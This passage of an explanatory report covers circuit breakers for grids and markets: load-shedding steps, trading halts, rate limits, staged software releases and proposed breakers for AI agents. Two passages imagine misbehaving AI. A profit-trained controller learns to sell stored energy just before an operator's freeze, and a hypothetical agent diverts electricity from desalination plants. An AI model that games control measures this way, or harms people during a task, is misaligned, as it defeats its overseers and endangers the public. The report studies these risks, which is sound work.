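| Rate limit | None, as it always applies | Caps how fast output may change | Immediate | Not needed |
| Fallback to a fixed rule | Bad data, or an unsafe action | Replaces the learned policy | A fraction of a second | Readings stay normal for a set time |
| Manual takeover | A person decides to intervene | The person controls equipment directly | Usually minutes | The person hands control back |

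### Load shedding step by step

The western North American grid has had a coordinated load-shedding plan since 1997, the year after three large disturbances. WECC's *Off-Nominal Frequency Load Shedding Plan* (2011), from the council that oversees the grid's reliability, sets out five main steps. Relays and line breakers have 14 cycles, or 0.23 seconds, to complete each one.

| Frequency falls to | Demand cut | Running total |
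|---|---|---|
| 59.1 Hz | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 58.9 Hz | 5.9% | 11.2% |
| 58.7 Hz | 6.5% | 17.7% |
| 58.5 Hz | 6.7% | 24.4% |
| 58.3 Hz | 6.7% | 31.1% |

Suppose generation suddenly falls 15% short of demand on a 60 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and reserves provide no help. Frequency falls at about 60 × 0.15 / 8 = 1.1 Hz per second and reaches 59.1 Hz in 0.8 seconds. It passes 58.9 Hz before the first block of load has disconnected. Three blocks disconnect, and frequency stops falling at about 58.6 Hz, roughly 1.5 seconds after the loss.

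The three blocks remove 17.7% of demand, slightly more than the shortage, so frequency starts to rise. If it overshoots, the plan reconnects some customers automatically, starting with 1.1% of demand after 30 seconds at 60.5 Hz. At 60.9 Hz, another 2.3% returns within a quarter of a second. If frequency stays low, the plan cuts up to 6% more in stages over a minute.

Any other automatic reconnection must wait 30 minutes after frequency recovers to above 59.95 Hz. It can then restore at most 2% of demand every five minutes, so reversing a full 31.1% cut would take well over an hour.

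Other North American regions use different steps. NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, the continent-wide standard, requires plans that can handle a shortage of up to 25% in any area that might become an island. SERC (2021), which covers the south-eastern United States, asks for the ability to cut at least 30% of peak demand in three or more steps.

In the summer case that WECC's *2024-2026 Underfrequency Load Shedding Program Assessment* (2026) simulates, a 25% shortage would be about 47,000 MW, far more than any vendor's controllers are likely to cause. Load shedding could therefore contain even a very large failure of AI controllers by cutting off millions of people, but only if the failure caused low frequency. The Spanish blackout began with high voltage, and ENTSO-E's panel has since recommended that emergency plans also cover fast voltage changes.

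WECC's simulations show that load shedding can also cause high voltage. Frequency stayed within the required limits in all 12 simulations, but in five of them voltage was too high relative to frequency at some generators. The problem may be smaller on the real grid, because few of the simulated devices that correct voltage could respond during a run.

In some of the simulations, engineers staggered the generator trips because tripping too many at once caused numerical problems. They reasoned that real generators would not all trip at the same moment. That is usually true of separate power stations, but units in a fleet that share a hidden flaw could all fail at once.

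Rooftop solar also complicates load shedding. At noon, a neighbourhood may be sending power to the grid, so disconnecting it would deepen the shortage. South Australia has begun to turn off load-shedding relays automatically where power is flowing back into the grid.

### Splitting a grid into islands

Islanding stops a disturbance from spreading by opening the lines that carry it. Under the WECC plan, western utilities may disconnect from their neighbours if frequency falls to 57.9 Hz for one second, though staying connected is preferred. This threshold is below the last load-shedding step, so utilities first try to save the connected grid by shedding load. A separate automatic scheme can split the whole western grid into a northern and a southern island. After a blackout in 2011, engineers identified 14 islands that might form but decided that planning for these two was enough.

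Each island has to balance its own supply and demand from the moment it separates. If a region uses 10,000 MW and imports 1,500 MW of that, separation leaves it 15% short, and it has to shed load within a second or two.

Islanding also cannot contain a common-cause failure in software. It can keep overloads from spreading, but a faulty update or price signal sent over the internet will reach controllers on both sides of the island's border.

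### Trading halts and price bands

After the flash crash of May 2010, US exchanges introduced five-minute trading pauses for individual shares. Starting in 2013, they replaced these with price bands. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes, and nobody can trade outside it. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes.

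The bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,100 points within minutes of opening. Staff at the SEC, the US stock market regulator, counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. That morning some shares had not started trading and others had halted, so the firms could not value the baskets and many held back from trading. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that one Vanguard fund fell 32% while the shares it held fell 9%.

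Halts in shares thus helped cause halts in funds. Some funds reopened and immediately hit another band, often because their price was recovering too fast. Regulators kept the bands but changed how exchanges set the first price of the day and how they reopen trading after a halt.

China's stock market circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On the first afternoon the index fell 5%, and about six minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7%. On 7 January both halts came so quickly that the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

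The Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, again for 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. In March 2020 the index triggered the 7% halt on four days but never the 13% halt.

### Do traders rush to act before a halt?

China's regulator blamed a "magnet effect". A trader who expects trading to halt when the market is down 7% has a reason to sell at 6%, while they still can. If many traders do this, their selling pushes the price to the threshold and triggers the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that rational traders can produce this effect, and that a breaker can make the price more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold.

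The Chinese events fit this explanation but don't prove it. Investors were also worried about a falling currency and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so prices might have kept falling anyway.

Studies of other markets disagree about whether prices accelerate as they approach a limit, which is known as the magnet effect. David Cho, Jeffrey Russell and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but they found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, where one would expect panic. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange. An industry group that reviewed the US trading halts of March 2020 concluded that the halts had calmed the market, although the exchanges that took part had an interest in defending their own rules.

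The length of time traders are locked out may explain part of the difference. In Taiwan, a price could stay at its limit for the rest of the day, while in Spain, reaching a limit triggered an auction lasting about five minutes. Traders have less reason to hurry if they know they can act again soon. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) studied the short pauses introduced in the US after 2010 and found that they helped traders discover a fair price, but that volatility rose and trading became more expensive afterwards.

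Unlike a protection relay, a learned policy might anticipate a halt. If a grid operator froze battery output whenever frequency fell to a certain level, a controller trained for profit could learn to sell its stored energy just before the freeze.

Evidence on whether language models herd is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that in experiments at the US Federal Reserve, AI agents followed one another less than people did. Another study found that models copied analysts' ratings when their instructions included them. Neither result shows how agents would behave in a live market.

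### Rate limits and random delays

A rate limit caps how fast a controller may change its output. ENTSO-E found that some Spanish plants without a rate limit changed output so quickly that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off.

In the earlier model of controllers that correct a shared error, a rate limit keeps the swings small but does not end them. Suppose five controllers each try to correct half of an 80 MW surplus. Without a limit, the error grows from 80 to −120, 180 and −270 MW. If each controller can change its output by only 10 MW per step, the error falls from 80 to 30 MW, then alternates between −20 and 30 MW. The limit on each controller has to tighten as the fleet grows, for the reason the Dutch trade associations gave.

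A strict rate limit can also block a useful response. Batteries can deliver full power in well under a second, which is valuable when frequency is falling by 1 Hz per second. If a rule let them change output by only 20% of their capacity per minute, they would do almost nothing before load shedding began. It makes more sense to limit how fast batteries respond to prices and schedules, and to exempt their response to a measured fall in frequency.

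Random delays prevent devices from starting together. British regulations require new home and workplace car chargers to wait a random time of up to ten minutes before they start charging or change their charging rate. A remote command can raise the maximum to 30 minutes, and owners can override the delay.

Suppose 100,000 chargers of 7 kW return after a power cut. If they start together, they add 700 MW at once, which affects frequency as much as losing a 700 MW power station. Spread over ten minutes, they add

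700 MW / 600 seconds = 1.2 MW per second

The total is still 700 MW, but power stations have time to increase their output.

The delays must differ between devices. Programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value, and identical programs with the same starting value produce the same numbers. If a manufacturer ships 100,000 chargers with the same starting value, they could all wait exactly 212 seconds.

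### Simple rules and human operators

A simpler controller can back up one that may behave unpredictably. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes a design in which a complex controller runs the equipment while a monitor watches the equipment's state. If the equipment nears a state from which the simple controller could not recover it, the monitor switches control to that controller. Engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller.

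For a battery, the simple controller could use the rule that conventional power stations follow:

increase in output = capacity × (fall in frequency / normal frequency) / 0.05

If frequency falls by 0.3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, the battery adds 0.005 / 0.05 = 10% of its capacity. Thousands of batteries can follow this rule safely because each responds in proportion to the frequency change, provided their combined response is not too strong. Switching to the rule is riskier because if a faulty weather feed sends 10,000 batteries to their fallback in the same second, their combined output may jump. Moving each battery from its current output to the rule's over a few minutes would avoid the jump, unless frequency is already outside its normal range.

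Human operators can't take over quickly enough to stop a fast cascade. A person can press a button about a quarter of a second after seeing a light, but an operator first has to understand what is happening. In Spain, the last alternating-current lines to France opened 24 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped, too soon for staff to connect the remaining reactors by hand. Operators have more time when trouble builds slowly, as it did in Ohio, or during the recovery.

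People may not act even when they have enough time. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, cites the example of pilots, who are required to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, perhaps because the aircraft is too fast or too high. They do so in only about 3% of such cases. Most of the other landings probably end safely, which may lead crews to think the rule is overcautious. Control room staff could come to think the same of alarms that are rarely followed by serious problems.

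Stopping a controller also may not repair the damage it has caused. In a hypothetical case from the same study, an AI agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After someone halts the agent, the plants need days to return to full capacity.

### Releasing changes in stages

Operators can also limit how fast new software spreads. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon program. The update, a small file that described attacks to look for, led the program to read a 21st input value when only 20 existed. Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again at each restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands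 of flights.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But files describing new attacks went to all machines at once, because customers wanted protection quickly. If the company had sent the faulty file to 1% of the machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and it could have stopped the release within minutes. It has since started releasing these files in stages too.

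This method works well for flaws that show up independently on different machines. If a flaw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing each machine on any given day, a week's trial on 85,000 machines has a 99.7% chance of revealing it. It works badly for a flaw that only a rare, shared event can expose. If a rapid series of voltage dips happens about once a year, a week's trial has only a 2% chance of including one. Adding more sites in the same area doesn't help, because the same event affects them all.

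A small first stage can also miss dangers that depend on how many controllers have the update. For example, if the update makes each controller respond more strongly to a shared signal, the resulting swings may appear only when half of the fleet has it.

Grid companies could reduce both risks by replaying rare disturbances in a simulator before each release and measuring the fleet's combined response at every stage. They could also keep part of the fleet on the previous version, which would limit the megawatts exposed to a new flaw but leave those sites without the latest security fixes for longer.

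### When the breaker spreads the failure

The main objection to circuit breakers is that installing the same one at every site creates another fleet of identical controllers. The relays in the 2003 blackout and the voltage-dip counters in Virginia's data centres were protective devices, but their shared settings caused mass disconnections. However, thousands of load-shedding relays in western North America also share the same few settings, and they protect the grid. Whether shared settings cause harm depends mainly on how each device's action affects the measurement that triggered it.

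| Automatic action | Effect on the trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off customers at low frequency | Frequency rises | Further cuts become less likely |
| Disconnecting an overloaded line | Load on other lines rises | More lines may disconnect |
| Disconnecting a plant that absorbs reactive power at high voltage | Voltage rises | More plants may disconnect |
| Halting a share | Funds that hold it become harder to price | More halts may follow |

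If tripping a breaker worsens the condition that triggers it, the breaker is dangerous even when every copy works well and the copies have different thresholds, as in Spain. Before installing any breaker, engineers should therefore check how the measurement that triggers it changes when many copies trip.

Thresholds are graded because an action in the right direction can still be too large, as with Germany's 50.2 Hz rule. In the example of a 15% shortage, the western plan cut 17.7% of demand and left a surplus of 2.7%. If all the relays had shared one threshold, they would have cut 31.1% and left a surplus of 16.1%. The thresholds must also be far enough apart for each action to take effect before the next begins. China's were too close together for this.

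A breaker should not lock equipment out indefinitely. Counters that track voltage dips kept some data centres in Virginia off the grid for hours in 2024, and traders in China had to fear that a halt would last the rest of the day. Automatic retries can also cause harm, as they did when a power line in Virginia repeatedly reclosed, so they should be few and well spaced, on a schedule that other companies on the grid know.

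Customers, chargers and batteries also need to return gradually, because returning all at once can cause a second disturbance. The western limit of 2% every five minutes and the British random delay both address this. A grid operator could set the pace according to how fast power stations can adjust their output, and stop the return if frequency begins to fall.

### Breakers for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered circuit breakers for markets where AI agents trade with one another. The triggers would include a sudden increase in transactions and one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources. The mildest responses would raise the cost of transactions or limit how often the fastest agents could act, and the strongest would pause all non-essential agents. Full operation could resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained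 it.

The proposal has graded responses but no time limit. An open-ended pause may be acceptable for agents that write financial reports. On a grid, controllers that supply reserve would have to count as essential, or a pause could cause the shortage it was meant to prevent.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory transaction delays and tiered breakers. It emphasises that the available controls depend on who governs the agents. One company can stop all of its own agents, but nobody can stop all the agents that many companies run on the open internet. A grid falls between these cases, because many companies own the equipment but connect it under one operator's rules.

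*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OWASP, a software security organisation, recommends preset caps on how far one agent's fault can spread. For batteries, such a cap could be set in megawatts.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) gives an example of a circuit breaker for 17 agents that depend on one another's output. When one agent fails, the breaker blocks every agent that relies on it directly or indirectly, six in this example. This keeps bad output from spreading but takes seven of the 17 agents out of service when only one was faulty. If the agents controlled equal shares of a grid's reserve, the breaker would remove 41% of that reserve.

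Circuit breakers have rarely been tested in systems with many AI agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a simulated market with up to 800 agents, price bands and a ten-minute freeze on orders. Such a market lets researchers compare breakers under identical conditions, but it has no power lines or relays. *Agentic Trading* (2026) notes a lack of studies on the combined effect of many agents on a market at scale, and treats simulations mainly as a source of hypotheses. No published study appears to have tested a breaker on a realistic simulated grid run by many learned controllers.

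*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* also reviewed the published designs of 15 trading systems based on language models. None described a fast way to interrupt the system in an emergency. TradingAgents, the most widely used, typically took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. The Spanish grid went from its first large disconnection to a complete blackout in 32 seconds, so a breaker for agents this slow would have to run in separate, faster equipment, such as the inverter or a relay at the grid connection.
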